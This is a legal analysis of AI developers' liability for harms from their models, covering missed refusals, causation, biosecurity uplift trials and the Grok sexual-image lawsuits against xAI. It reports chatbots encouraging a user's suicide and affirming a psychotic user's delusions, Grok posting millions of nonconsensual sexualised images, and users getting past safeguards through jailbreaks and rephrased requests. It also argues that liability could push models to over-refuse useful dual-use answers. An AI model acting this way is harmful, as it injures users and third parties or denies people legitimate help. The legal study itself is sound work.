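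When a smaller accident reveals a larger risk, he would add punitive damages for that risk. In his example, an AI system running a drug trial deceives people into taking part, and 100 of them suffer $100,000 of harm each. The jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each participant would receive an extra $20 million. A similar award might follow if a model helped someone start a small outbreak that could easily have become a pandemic. Such awards would be difficult under current law, which generally requires malice or recklessness for punitive damages, and courts are reluctant to let them far exceed the compensation. A jury would also have to estimate the probability and cost of a catastrophe that never happened.

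Geistfeld raises a different objection, about insurance. In an abstract posted by the tort law professor Robinette, Geistfeld points out that many injured people already have health insurance. If developers' liability insurance covers the same injuries, people pay for that cover twice, the second time through higher prices. He argues that the extra cost could exceed the value of any gain in safety. The objection is weaker for a murdered person's family, whose greatest losses no health policy covers. It also assumes that the people protected are the ones paying the higher prices, which is often untrue of strangers.

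### Whether releasing a model is abnormally dangerous

Weil thinks courts can already treat the creation of powerful AI systems as an abnormally dangerous activity. Under section 20 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, such an activity must create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage.

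Missed refusals do not easily meet the first condition, because someone who asks a chatbot to help him poison his neighbours is not taking reasonable care. If every user behaved properly, the danger would largely disappear. Courts have reasoned similarly about weapons. Ramakrishnan cites *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), in which Oregon's Supreme Court held that the danger must be inherent in the activity and not come from improper use. Courts have also generally refused to apply the rule to sellers of dangerous things, as opposed to their users. An AI agent that causes harm unprompted fits Weil's comparison with the tiger better than a chatbot that follows a criminal's instructions.

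The second condition will become harder to meet as more companies develop models with dangerous abilities. A developer might argue that chatbots are already in common usage because hundreds of millions of people use them. Weil could reply that only a few companies train frontier models, but the Restatement treats electric wires and gas mains as common even where one company runs them all. Shavell thinks the condition is a mistake, because an activity does not become less dangerous when many people engage in it, and the total harm may be greater.

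A legislature could ignore these conditions and make developers strictly liable for certain dangerous capabilities. Ramakrishnan doubts that it could define those capabilities well. A model that can attack a power grid by itself is plainly dangerous, but it is less clear what to do about one that can find flaws in sophisticated code, or one that finds them only in simple code. He argues that the three really differ in how much harm each is likely to do and how good the reason is for releasing it, which negligence law already considers. *Rethinking Robot Liability* (2026) also rejects blanket strict liability for AI, but grants that plaintiffs may struggle to prove negligence or a defect in a neural network.

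The bills Weil has worked on are much narrower than his theory. In 2025 he helped design one in Rhode Island for cases such as when a user tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business and it steals people's identities without being told to. A similar later bill, the Rhode Island General Assembly's *An Act Relating to Courts and Civil Procedure* (2026), would make developers liable "regardless of the degree of care they exercised", but only if the user neither intended the AI's conduct nor caused it through negligence. A man who asks for an attack plan intends to get one, so the bill would not cover most missed refusals. It might help a family whose child received dangerous suggestions he had not asked for.

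### The answers developers would stop giving

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that a developer would pay for all the harm its model does but receive only part of the benefit. The developer of his coding tutor would have to compensate everyone its pupils hacked, but it gets no share of what the honest pupils earn. The same rule would make a developer liable if its tool for sending email efficiently also helped somebody spread malware.

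Suppose a model answers 1,000,000 questions of a certain kind about computer security. In this invented example, each answer is worth $2 to the people it helps and earns the developer 2 cents, and misuse of the answers causes $500,000 of harm in total. Society gains $1.5 million if the model answers. Under strict liability, the developer earns $20,000 and pays $500,000, so it is better off training the model to refuse. Under negligence, a court that thought the answers justified would not make the developer pay, so the developer would let the model keep answering.

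Weil replies that the government should reward public benefits directly, through grants, tax credits and prizes, instead of letting developers impose risks on strangers. Shavell also recommends combining strict liability with subsidies. Ramakrishnan answers that even a lavish subsidy would not change what the model refuses. In the example, a $10 million research grant would make no difference, because the developer keeps it whether or not the model answers these questions. A payment of more than 48 cents for each answer would work, but somebody would have to decide which answers qualified. Ramakrishnan thinks no legislature is likely to create such a scheme, and that running it would take a lot of expertise.

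Weil's better reply is that customers can cover the cost of liability through higher prices. If an answer is worth $2 to a user, he should be willing to pay for the 50 cents of harm that such answers cause on average. This works when the benefit goes to a paying user, but not when the user has a free account or when most of the benefit goes to strangers, as when a researcher uses the answer to fix software that everybody runs. Developers also tend to sell subscriptions covering every subject, so dropping one risky subject might lose them very few subscribers. Ramakrishnan's fear of lost answers therefore seems justified for many questions that have both good and bad uses.

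The objection that liability without fault would make models refuse too much has less force against a rule limited to plainly harmful requests, since society loses nothing when a model refuses to help plan a massacre. Even under that rule, a developer trying to eliminate the last few missed refusals would have to block more of the honest requests that resemble harmful ones.

### Inferring negligence from the model's conduct

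Ramakrishnan's middle option still requires fault but makes it easier to prove. If a model behaves in a clearly flawed way, the plaintiff could take her case to the jury without an expert witness or any other evidence that the developer was careless. The jury could then infer negligence but would not have to. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved that it had taken reasonable care.

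Under the negligence doctrine of *res ipsa loquitur* (Latin for "the thing speaks for itself"), a court can infer negligence from an accident of a type that ordinarily happens because someone in the defendant's position was negligent. To make the doctrine more definite for AI, Ramakrishnan suggests defining a malfunction as conduct that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a human did it, or as conduct that violates a clear safety expectation of users or third parties. Courts could use either definition or both. Because this is a rule of negligence, it would apply even if a court held that the model was not a product.

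His examples are a chatbot that encourages a user to kill himself and one that tells a psychotic user that his family really is plotting against him. He reasons that in such cases the developer probably either failed to test for an obvious danger or knew about it and released the model anyway. The rule would also help plaintiffs who can't find an expert. Many specialists used to work for the leading developers, may still own shares in them, or depend on them for access to their models.

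One drawback of liability without fault is that plaintiffs would have less reason to investigate how a developer makes its decisions, and such investigations can expose dangers to the public. Ramakrishnan thinks plaintiffs will investigate anyway. The lawyers for Adam Raine's parents, for example, already allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week.

Inferring negligence from a missed refusal is more reliable when careless developers account for a larger share of the misses. Suppose careful developers miss 0.1 percent of harmful requests and careless ones miss 5 percent. If each group receives 1,000,000 harmful requests, careless developers account for 50,000 of the 51,000 misses, and a jury that always infers negligence will be right 98 percent of the time. But if the two groups together receive 1,000,000 harmful requests and only 1 percent go to careless developers,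 those developers produce 500 misses and the careful ones produce 990. The same jury would then be wrong about two times in three. A developer should therefore be able to rebut the inference with evidence of its own miss rate and of how it tested the model.

The doctrine would reach some kinds of missed refusal much more easily than others:

- **Open requests.** It should usually apply when the user announces a plan to kill and the model helps. A person who knowingly gave that help could be an accomplice, and the public clearly expects a refusal.
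- **Disguised requests and those with good and bad uses.** It should rarely apply. A librarian who answers an innocent-looking question commits no wrong, and Ramakrishnan suggests that courts might keep a high bar for such claims. The answer might change if the user had revealed his purpose earlier in the conversation.
- **Jailbreaks.** Much depends on how the trick works. If the user merely asks the model to play a poisoner and then requests a real recipe, the danger remains obvious. If an expert needs days to find an input that disguises the request completely, the model's answer is weak evidence of carelessness.
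- **Altered open-weight models.** It should not normally apply once someone has trained the refusals out, because the answer then reflects that person's work. The victim would need other evidence that publishing the model was careless.

### Exempting base models

Andrew Ng argues that only applications should carry liability, because a model is like an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He makes this comparison in *Blenders Versus Bombs*, a letter opposing a California AI bill. In a passage quoted in From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, he predicts that if motor makers had to pay for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful. An opinion piece in Time adds that an AI provider cannot control how people will use its technology.

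The comparison is a good argument against making developers pay for every misuse, but a poor one for exempting them completely. A motor works the same way in a bomb as in a blender, but a developer can train a model to refuse an open request to build a bomb. Ng's rule would help OpenAI very little in most of the pending suits, because ChatGPT is an application. It would mainly protect developers that publish their models or sell access to other companies.

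Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, describes a March 2026 White House proposal that would bar states from making a developer pay when someone else breaks the law with its model. Unlike Ng's rule, the proposal could protect OpenAI when someone plans a murder with ChatGPT.

Existing law gives component makers some protection. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), California's Supreme Court held that companies that made valves and pumps for warships were not liable for asbestos parts made by others. One of its reasons was that a manufacturer could hardly insure against the hidden risks of every product used with its own. Ramakrishnan applies similar reasoning to a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases. The university may have to compensate a patient who gets a wrong diagnosis, but the original developer should not have to, unless it had reason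 to expect carelessness.

That protection applies only if the component was sound when its maker supplied it. If a base model readily helps with a poisoning before anyone has altered it, it was already defective when the application's maker received it. A small company building a homework app may be able to add a filter, but it cannot repeat the developer's safety training and may know little about how the model was tested. Exempting the developer would leave the victim to sue a company that could do much less to prevent the harm and might be unable to pay for it.

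## Whether a refusal would have prevented the harm

A plaintiff who proves that a developer was careless, or that its model was defective, can still lose on causation. She must also show that the model's answer contributed to her injury and that a better safeguard would have prevented the injury. Both are questions of fact, separate from whether the user's crime was a superseding cause. The second is usually harder to prove because it depends on what the user would have done after a refusal.

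### The answer and the missing safeguard

Courts separate these two points in medical cases too. US government medical staff prescribed Mrs Zuchowicz twice the maximum dose of a drug called Danocrine, and she developed a rare and fatal disease of the arteries in her lungs. In *Zuchowicz v. United States*, Calabresi (1998) wrote for a federal appeals court that her husband had to show first that the drug caused her illness, and then that the overdose did. If the normal dose would have made her just as ill, the staff's carelessness would not have harmed her.

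With a chatbot, the model corresponds to the drug and the missing safeguard to the overdose. The victim of a shooting must show that the gunman used the model's answer and that he would not have shot her if the model had refused. Ramakrishnan calls the second requirement "tortious-aspect causation", a term he takes from other scholars. She has to prove each point only on the balance of probabilities, and the answer need not be the sole cause of her injury.

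### When a refusal might have changed nothing

The developer's simplest reply is that the user could have found the information with a search engine, as OpenAI argues in the Florida State University case. The strength of this argument depends on whether this particular user would probably have found it. The argument is strong for information about when the student union is busiest, since Phoenix Ikner was a student there and could have seen this for himself. It is weaker if the user would not have known what to search for, or if the model turned scattered facts into a plan.

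The developer can also argue that another model would have answered. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), its open-weight model Beam refuses or redirects 88.9 percent of harmful requests, more than the other leading open-weight models in the comparison, so even Beam lets through about one in nine. Some users do switch models. OpenAI says that after ChatGPT became more cautious, the Tumbler Ridge attacker said she would use another company's model.

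If every developer were equally careless, this argument would let them all escape liability, because each could say that another's chatbot would have given the same help. Section 27 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm prevents this when a user got a workable plan from each of two chatbots. If either plan would have been enough to cause the harm, both count as causes. But the section does not cover a chatbot the user never consulted. A court could refuse to let a developer rely on a competitor's hypothetical carelessness, though the usual test of causation contains no such exception.

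A user who meets a refusal may also rephrase the request. Suppose the missing filter would have stopped each attempt with a probability of 90 percent, independently of the others. The chance that it would have stopped six attempts in a row is 0.9⁶, or 53 percent, and for seven it falls to 48 percent. Under a more-likely-than-not standard, the plaintiff should therefore win if the user would have tried six times but lose if he would have tried seven. A filter that stops 99 percent of attempts would more likely than not stop up to 68 in a row. The plaintiff can strengthen her case by arguing that the developer should also have monitored accounts, since monitoring can detect repeated attempts.

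Sometimes a refusal would only have delayed an attack. A wounded passer-by then has to show that a refusal would have made the attack less likely or less deadly. It isn't enough that even a day's delay would have saved him because he would have been somewhere else. Pennsylvania's highest court rejected similar reasoning in *Berry v. Sugar Notch Borough* (1899), where a tree fell on a speeding tram and the borough argued that the driver's speed had put the tram under it at that moment. The court treated this as chance, because speeding does not make trees more likely to fall on trams.

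### How much models help

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much models help people do dangerous things. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading models of mid-2025. Over eight weeks, the novices attempted five laboratory tasks based on the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Only 5.2 percent of those with models completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without. The models did help people get further through the intermediate steps, and those who had them succeeded in growing cells about six days sooner. Both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model.

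So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues calculated that it had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of completing the core tasks. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models tested are also old now. In reflections published by METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, one of the researchers notes that four new leading models came out during the trial.

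The bigger limitation for a court is that the researchers compared access to models whose safety classifiers were off with no access to models. A chatbot that refused plainly dangerous requests would still have explained how to keep cells alive, so its refusals would have removed only part of whatever help the models gave. The trial therefore provides evidence about whether a model's answers contribute to harm, but little evidence about whether a safeguard would have prevented that harm.

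Models helped much more with biology that people can do at a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices hard biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5 percent to more than 17 percent, which the researchers report as a 4.16-fold improvement in the odds of a correct answer. On one task, everyone received the key scientific paper at the start, and those with models did no better than those without. This supports the developer's argument about search engines, because it suggests that a model may add little once a person has the right source. But the result comes from only one task, and the researchers had accidentally left out part of the instructions.

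Participants with access to models could switch between them, as a real attacker could. Zhang and colleagues found that 89.6 percent of these participants gave no indication of difficulty getting past safeguards. Some may never have met a refusal, so this does not show that they defeated one. The researchers also suspect that determined users look for another route when refused, because refusals are easy to recognise. If so, a refusal by one model in 2025 would often have done little by itself to prevent the harm.

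Newer models may help more with laboratory work than those in the 2025 trial did. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the research, cites a finding that current leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. A novice might still be unable to follow accurate instructions, but the finding makes the 2025 trial weak evidence of what someone could do with a model released in late 2026.

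*Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a computer system, with permission, to find its weaknesses). One member of each pair could use a coding agent running a DeepSeek model, and the other could use no language model. After eight hours on identical test networks, those with the model had found more genuine weaknesses and got into more machines. But someone without the model got the highest individual score, and the model working alone got into none of the internal machines.

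A lawyer could use these results to argue that a model makes an ordinary attacker more dangerous. They would be less useful against a developer whose customer was already an expert. They also provide little evidence about refusals, because Yu and colleagues chose this model partly because it would rarely interrupt authorised testing for safety reasons. A stronger model might need much less human help.

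### From group averages to one user

Courts face a similar problem when a chemical raises the rate of a disease that people also get for other reasons. In a 2005 draft of its commentary on section 28 of the Restatement, the American Law Institute explained that group studies cannot identify which individuals fell ill because of the chemical. If exposure more than doubles the risk, more than half of the exposed people who fall ill would have stayed well without the exposure, so courts generally let a jury find causation.

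If exposure multiplies the risk by R, the model made the difference in (R − 1)/R of successes. At the laboratory trial's estimate of 1.42, that is about 30 percent, which is too few. At 2.62, the top of the plausible range, it is 62 percent, which would be enough. The rise from 5 to 17 percent in the computer-based study gives about 71 percent, but that study measured correct answers to biology questions, not attacks.

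This arithmetic applies only to people who resemble those in the study. A real attacker may be more skilled or more persistent than a paid volunteer, or may already have the right book. For plaintiffs, a chat log is much better evidence than anything available in most chemical cases. It records the user's questions, the model's answers and their timing, which investigators can compare with what the user did next.

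No such trial is possible for suicide, since nobody could ethically assign suicidal people to a chatbot that would help them die. Some indirect evidence comes from the suicide researcher Richard Seiden's 1978 study of 515 people whom others had stopped from jumping off the Golden Gate Bridge. About 94 percent were still alive or had died of natural causes. Physically stopping someone does far more than declining to answer, so the study does not prove that refusals save lives. But it is good evidence against assuming that a suicidal person who is turned away will find another method, and delay can save a life if the crisis passes.

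### Opacity and relaxed proof

Weil argues that models are too opaque for victims to prove that a developer's carelessness caused their harm. As Ramakrishnan presents the argument, a victim may be able to show that a developer tested its model too little. She must also show that more testing would have led the developer to withhold the model or add a safeguard that worked, and nobody can trace that chain through the model's parameters. Weil would avoid the problem by making developers strictly liable.

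Strict liability of that kind would spare her from proving that the developer's carelessness caused her injury. She would still have to prove that the model contributed to it, so the developer could argue that the user already had the information. Opacity is less of a problem for failures to refuse than for many other failures, because an expert can run the conversation through the missing classifier. But the expert cannot test how the user would have reacted to a refusal.

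Ramakrishnan replies that courts often accept weaker proof of causation when the defendant was clearly negligent. One of the cases he cites, *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), also concerned a missing safeguard. A father and his young son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard and no sign saying so, in breach of state law. No witness could explain how they drowned, and a lifeguard would have been a witness. California's highest court required the motel to prove that its failure had not caused the deaths. In *Gardner v. National Bulk Carriers* (1962), a ship's captain did not turn back for a missing crewman whom nobody had seen for more than five hours. A federal appeals court awarded full damages, although the man might already have drowned.

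Calabresi stated a more general rule in *Zuchowicz*. If an act was negligent because it made a certain kind of accident more likely, and "a mishap of that very sort did happen", a jury may find that the negligence caused it. The defendant must then produce evidence to the contrary. In his example, a vehicle without lights is involved in a collision at night, and its driver could point to bright street lamps or a full moon. Abraham (2013) described *Zuchowicz* as the most "provocative" decision on what he calls self-proving causation, and Ramakrishnan concedes that Calabresi's wording may be unusually generous to plaintiffs.

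The rule fits a careless failure to refuse fairly well, because refusals are meant to reduce the risk of an attack. If a model supplies a plan and the user carries it out, a jury could infer that a refusal would have mattered. The developer could rebut that inference with a search history showing that the user had already found the same information. But the rule does not help a victim who can't show that the attacker used the answer, whereas in *Zuchowicz* medical experts had first testified that the drug caused the illness.

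Ramakrishnan also cites the heeding presumption. When a maker fails to give a warning, many courts presume that the user would have followed it, because users can rarely prove this. A court could similarly presume that a user would have given up after a refusal. That is plausible for a parent asking about a dose of medicine, and for many people in a suicidal crisis. It is much less plausible for a man who has spent weeks planning a murder, because a refusal obstructs what the user wants instead of helping him get it, as a warning does.

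None of these rules helps a victim who cannot identify the model an attacker used, as may happen with an open-weight model. Ramakrishnan points out that because victims must prove causation, developers benefit from releasing models in this riskier way. Under negligence law, they must weigh that benefit against the chance that a court will find the release itself careless.

Oxford Law Blogs (2024) suggests market-share liability as a possible solution. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's highest court applied it to DES, a drug that harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. The daughters often could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills, so the court let them recover from each manufacturer according to its share of the market. Courts have been reluctant to extend this approach to other products. It fits AI models poorly because the manufacturers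 made DES to the same formula, whereas some models refuse far more often than others. Nobody knows each open-weight model's share of criminal use either. However, Yu and colleagues noticed that people using the same model tended to follow similar paths through the network, so the pattern of an attack might give a weak clue to the model behind it.

### Images, instructions and encouragement

Causation is easiest to prove when the model itself makes the harmful thing, as in the suits over Grok's sexualised images, because a refusal would have prevented each image. The developer can argue that the user would have gone to another image generator. Some users would, but others act on impulse because the tool is in front of them. The same reasoning applies to some text. If ChatGPT wrote dozens of false psychological reports about Jane Doe, as she alleges, her former boyfriend might never have produced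 so many convincing ones without it.

Instructions cause harm only if someone follows them, so the plaintiff must show that the attacker used the chatbot's answer. If the chatbot suggested attacking at lunchtime and a gunman did so, the match is weak evidence, because lunchtime is an obvious choice. A match on an unusual detail is stronger evidence, and a mistake that appears in both the answer and the crime is stronger still. The plaintiff must then address whether the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere. That is easier with a tailored plan, such as the one ChatGPT allegedly wrote for the North Carolina woman who wanted to kill her husband, because no website contains it. The developer could still argue that someone determined to kill does not need a written plan.

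When a model has encouraged a user to do harm, the developer gains little from pointing to other sources. A search engine would not have spent months affirming Stein-Erik Soelberg's belief that his mother was trying to poison him. It is harder to prove how the conversations affected the user's mind. Ramakrishnan notes that OpenAI, in its answer in *Raine*, alleges that Adam was already mentally ill. Earlier illness does not rule out causation, since a chatbot may influence vulnerable people most, but it makes it harder to know what the user would have done without the chatbot. Ramakrishnan expects that in many such cases a judge would have little basis for letting the claim reach a jury without one of the rules that relax proof. The chat log can help show who first raised an idea and how the user's plans changed. The best evidence would be an exchange in which the user hesitated and the model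 urged him on.

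## Whether common industry safeguards set the standard of care

In a negligence claim, a plaintiff must prove that the developer fell below the standard of care, the level of caution the law requires. Showing that a refusal would have prevented her injury is not enough. Courts have hardly begun to define the standard for AI models, so lawyers on both sides turn to custom, meaning what other companies in the industry usually do.

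### The rule on custom

The leading American case is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). In March 1928, the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* were towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast when they met a gale off New Jersey, and two barges sank. Other tugs had heard the forecast by radio and taken shelter. The owner of these two had supplied no radios, and the sets their masters had brought aboard did not work. Judge Learned Hand found that only one company on the coast equipped its tugs with radios, but he held the owner liable anyway. He wrote that reasonable care usually matches common practice, but that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful device, and "Courts must in the end say what is required".

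Under the modern rule, in section 13 of the Third Restatement's volume on physical and emotional harm, following custom is evidence of care, and departing from it in a way that increases risk is evidence of negligence. A jury may find otherwise in either case. In practice, a departure tends to hurt a defendant more than compliance helps. A departure suggests that the precaution existed, that rivals could afford it and that the defendant should have known about it, whereas compliance may show only that everyone in the industry ran the same risk.

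A practice need not be universal to count as a custom. In *Trimarco v. Klein* (1982), a tenant was badly cut when his glass shower door broke, and he offered evidence that landlords had for years been replacing such doors with shatterproof ones. New York's highest court held that a custom need only be "fairly well defined and in the same calling or business". Custom is generally evidence of the standard of care rather than the standard itself, but courts usually let medical custom set the standard for doctors. AI developers do not belong to a comparable licensed profession whose judgement a court would defer to.

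Industry custom has a smaller role in strict liability, where the issue is not how careful the maker was. In *Kim v. Toyota* (2018), a driver blamed his crash on the lack of electronic stability control in his pickup truck. Toyota showed that no manufacturer fitted it to pickups as standard. California's Supreme Court allowed the evidence because it could help jurors judge whether the design balanced safety, cost and usefulness sensibly, but Toyota could not use it merely to argue that everyone else did the same. An AI developer in California could therefore use its rivals' practice as evidence that a stricter filter would have blocked too many legitimate requests, but the practice alone would not be a defense.

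### What "state of the art" means

Developers also defend themselves by saying that their safeguards are state of the art. Comment d to section 2 of the Restatement on products lists three meanings that courts have given this phrase: industry custom, the safest technology in commercial use, and technology at the cutting edge of scientific knowledge.

In *Boatland of Houston v. Bailey* (1980), the Texas Supreme Court distinguished custom, which is what an industry does, from the state of the art, which is what it could feasibly do. Samuel Bailey was thrown from his boat when it hit a stump, and the boat circled back and killed him. His family argued that the boat should have had a switch to stop the motor if the driver fell out. The court let the seller show that such switches had not been available when Bailey bought the boat.

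The meaning given to "state of the art" can matter for AI safeguards even within a single month. In December 2025, Anthropic was running its newer classifiers on real traffic without letting them block anything, so they were at the cutting edge but not yet protecting any product. A rival sued over a jailbreak that month would prefer the second meaning, the safest technology in commercial use, and the plaintiff would prefer the third, the cutting edge of knowledge. The Restatement's test, whether a safer design was practical, is meant to avoid this dispute. Under comment d, a jury may find a design defective even if no manufacturer had adopted the alternative, although a plaintiff will find it hard to win against the maker of the safest product on sale.

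### *Doe v. xAI*

The fullest argument from industry custom in an AI suit is in *Doe v. xAI*, a proposed class action that a South Carolina woman filed in a California federal court on January 23, 2026. On January 2 she had posted a photograph of herself, fully clothed, on the social network X. The next day she found that Grok had publicly posted an altered version showing her in a revealing bikini. According to the complaint, Berger Montague's *Jane Doe v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), X removed the altered image on the third day. Hendrix (2026), in *Breaking Down a Class Action Lawsuit Filed Over Grok 'Undressing' Controversy*, counts eleven claims, including product liability and negligence.

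Doe's lawyers list five safeguards that they call industry standard:

- filtering sexual and abusive images out of the training data
- red teaming by outside experts before release
- filters that check users' prompts
- system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives its model
- classifiers that check each finished image before anyone sees it

They allege that xAI left out or mishandled all five safeguards. For each one except the system prompts, they also allege that proper use would have prevented the images. That second claim seems too strong for red teaming, which only finds weaknesses that someone must then fix.

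Berger Montague's best evidence is one of Grok's system prompts, which xAI publishes. It gave Grok "no restrictions on adult sexual content or offensive content" unless instructions outside the prompt's policy section specified otherwise. A separate safety prompt prohibited child sexual abuse material but did not mention altered images of adult women. The lawyers have weaker evidence about Google and OpenAI, because neither company publishes its system prompts. They cite both companies' documents on data filtering but rely on reports of what the prompts contain.

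The complaint alleges that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images to X in nine days. The New York Times estimated that at least 41 percent of them, or 1.8 million, sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimated that 65 percent, or just over 3 million, sexualised men, women or children. Silverman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images*, reports that the center estimated from a random sample of 20,000 images that 23,000 of the full set appeared to depict children. That estimate rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could make it wrong by about a fifth in either direction. The totals count sexualised images whether or not the people in them consented.

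Even on the lower estimate, a classifier could have stopped far more sexualised images than it wrongly blocked other images. Suppose it had caught 95 percent of the 1.8 million sexualised images and wrongly blocked 1 percent of the other 2.6 million. It would have stopped about 1.7 million sexualised images and wrongly blocked 26,000 others, or one mistake for every 66 sexualised images stopped. Harmful requests are usually much rarer, and the same error rates then produce far more mistakes than correct blocks. xAI would therefore struggle to argue that checking Grok's images would have spoiled the product for honest users, unless it counted those who wanted lawful sexual images.

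### xAI's response and the rulings so far

xAI restricted Grok in stages. On January 8 it limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, which Doe's lawyers describe as charging for the abuse instead of stopping it. They cite an estimate that Grok was still making 1,500 such images an hour the next day. In mid-January the company announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. The complaint alleges that this had no effect in the United States.

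xAI gave its fullest public answer in November 2026, responding to later suits by two states. Silverman quotes a spokesperson who said that users had deliberately broken the terms of service and worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". The company said it had acted promptly, and that its classifiers screen every prompt and check every output. Circumvention may explain the images of children, since xAI had a rule about those, but it does not explain the images of adults well, because Grok's instructions placed few restrictions on them.

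xAI has so far argued mainly about where and when the case should be heard. It asked Judge P. Casey Pitts to move the case to Texas, citing X's terms of service, and to pause it during related criminal proceedings. According to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit* (2026), xAI said that three of the four plaintiffs had clicked a "Got it" button on notices of new terms. The plaintiffs' lawyers replied that xAI had not proved that the three agreed to the terms. The fourth plaintiff, who does not claim to be an X user, alleges that her father used Grok to alter images of her as a child.

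The plaintiffs have won these early disputes. *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says* (Kim, 2026) reports that they may keep their names secret, and Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that the judge refused to pause or move the case. But in July 2026, a federal judge in New York refused to stop St. Clair's suit from going to Texas, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Won’t Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok’s Sexual Images* (2026). No court appears to have decided whether xAI was negligent or whether Grok was defective.

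### Related suits

Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI in the same federal court in March 2026 over sexual images that someone had made from pictures of them. Their complaint, Lieff Cabraser's *Jane Doe 1 v. X.AI Corp. and X.AI LLC* (2026), lists more safeguards, including watermarks and checks against databases of known abuse images. The lawyers also name organisations they say set the industry's standards, such as the child safety charity Thorn, the engineering association IEEE, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Citing these organisations is better than pointing to two competitors, but some of the documents the lawyers cite are less firm than the word "standard" implies. NIST's AI 100-4, for example, is an overview of technical methods and does not require anyone to use them.

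The lawyers also argue that a model able to make sexual images of adults can't be prevented from making them of children, so a developer has to block both. This argument is fair for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can switch off every check outside the model itself. It is less convincing for a hosted model like Grok, because a classifier can examine each image before the user receives it.

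In July 2026 two more women joined the suit. One alleges that her stepfather used Grok to make about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single childhood photograph. Her lawyer says investigators told her that he chose Grok because it responded more readily to his prompts than other models did (Michigan Public, *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, 2026). If an investigator testified to that, it would be evidence that Grok was less strict than its rivals and that a refusal might have mattered. At present it is a second-hand account of what the stepfather, who is now dead, told or showed the police.

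Oregon and Virginia sued under their consumer protection laws on November 23, 2026. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked several industry-standard protections, including independent evaluations and effective monitoring of the ways people bypassed its restrictions. OPB's *Sexual images from Elon Musk’s AI chatbot harmed consumers* (2026) reports that Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges the company "stripped out industry-standard safeguards" to win users for a lagging product. Virginia seeks $2,500 for each wilful violation. Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says* reports that another proposed class action accuses xAI of training Grok on its own abusive images.

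### Whether the industry had a custom in January 2026

xAI's own advertising is useful evidence for the plaintiffs. When the company launched Grok in 2023, it promised that Grok would answer "spicy questions that are rejected by most other AI systems". A company that advertises what its rivals refuse can hardly deny knowing that they refuse it. But Grok could not make images at that time, so the boast proves less about pictures than about text.

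The same Michigan Public story, which NPR produced, contains the best evidence for xAI. In 2025, Google and OpenAI also changed their image tools in ways that let users strip people in images down to bikinis. By July 2026, both companies' chatbots refused NPR's prompt to put a woman in a bikini. The later refusals show that the safeguard was feasible, but a practice that began after the injury cannot prove what was customary when the injury occurred. This is a problem for Doe in particular, because Grok depicted her in a bikini. The industry may have had a firm custom against sexual images of children, a looser one against nudity, and no settled custom on swimwear.

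Industry custom is also less decisive when lawyers describe it broadly. Doe's lawyers allege that xAI "did not properly implement" prompt filtering and did not use an image classifier effectively, if it used one at all. xAI says it has classifiers. If the custom is merely to have a classifier, xAI may be able to show that it complied. But if the classifier must also work, someone has to specify how well, and developers have published no common figure.

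Doe can also win without proving a custom. In *The T.J. Hooper*, some tugs had radios and most did not, and Hand reasoned that those who thought the device necessary "were right, and the others too slack". A court could similarly treat Google's and OpenAI's data filtering as evidence that the precaution was known and affordable, and jurors would decide whether a careful company would have taken it.

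### What developers have promised

Custom is what companies do, so a promise is only indirect evidence of custom. But when many companies promise the same precaution, they show that they consider it reasonable. The table lists four pledges relevant to misuse and whether the two companies in the image lawsuits signed each one in the year it launched.

| Pledge | What the companies promised | xAI | Stability AI |
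|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023 | To test models for misuse before release, including with outside experts | No | Yes |
| Safety by Design, April 2024 | To keep child abuse material out of training data and test whether models can produce it | No | Yes |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, May 2024 | To publish a framework for handling severe risks | Yes | No |
| White House pledges on sexual image abuse, September 2024 | To stress-test models and remove nude images from training data where appropriate | No | No |

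xAI can argue that it never promised the precautions most relevant to Doe's case. That would defeat a claim that it broke its word, but custom binds companies that did not agree to it. The landlord in *Trimarco* had not promised anyone shatterproof glass. A better argument is that the September 2024 pledge drew few signatures. Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to remove nude images, and the words "where appropriate" left each of them to decide when.

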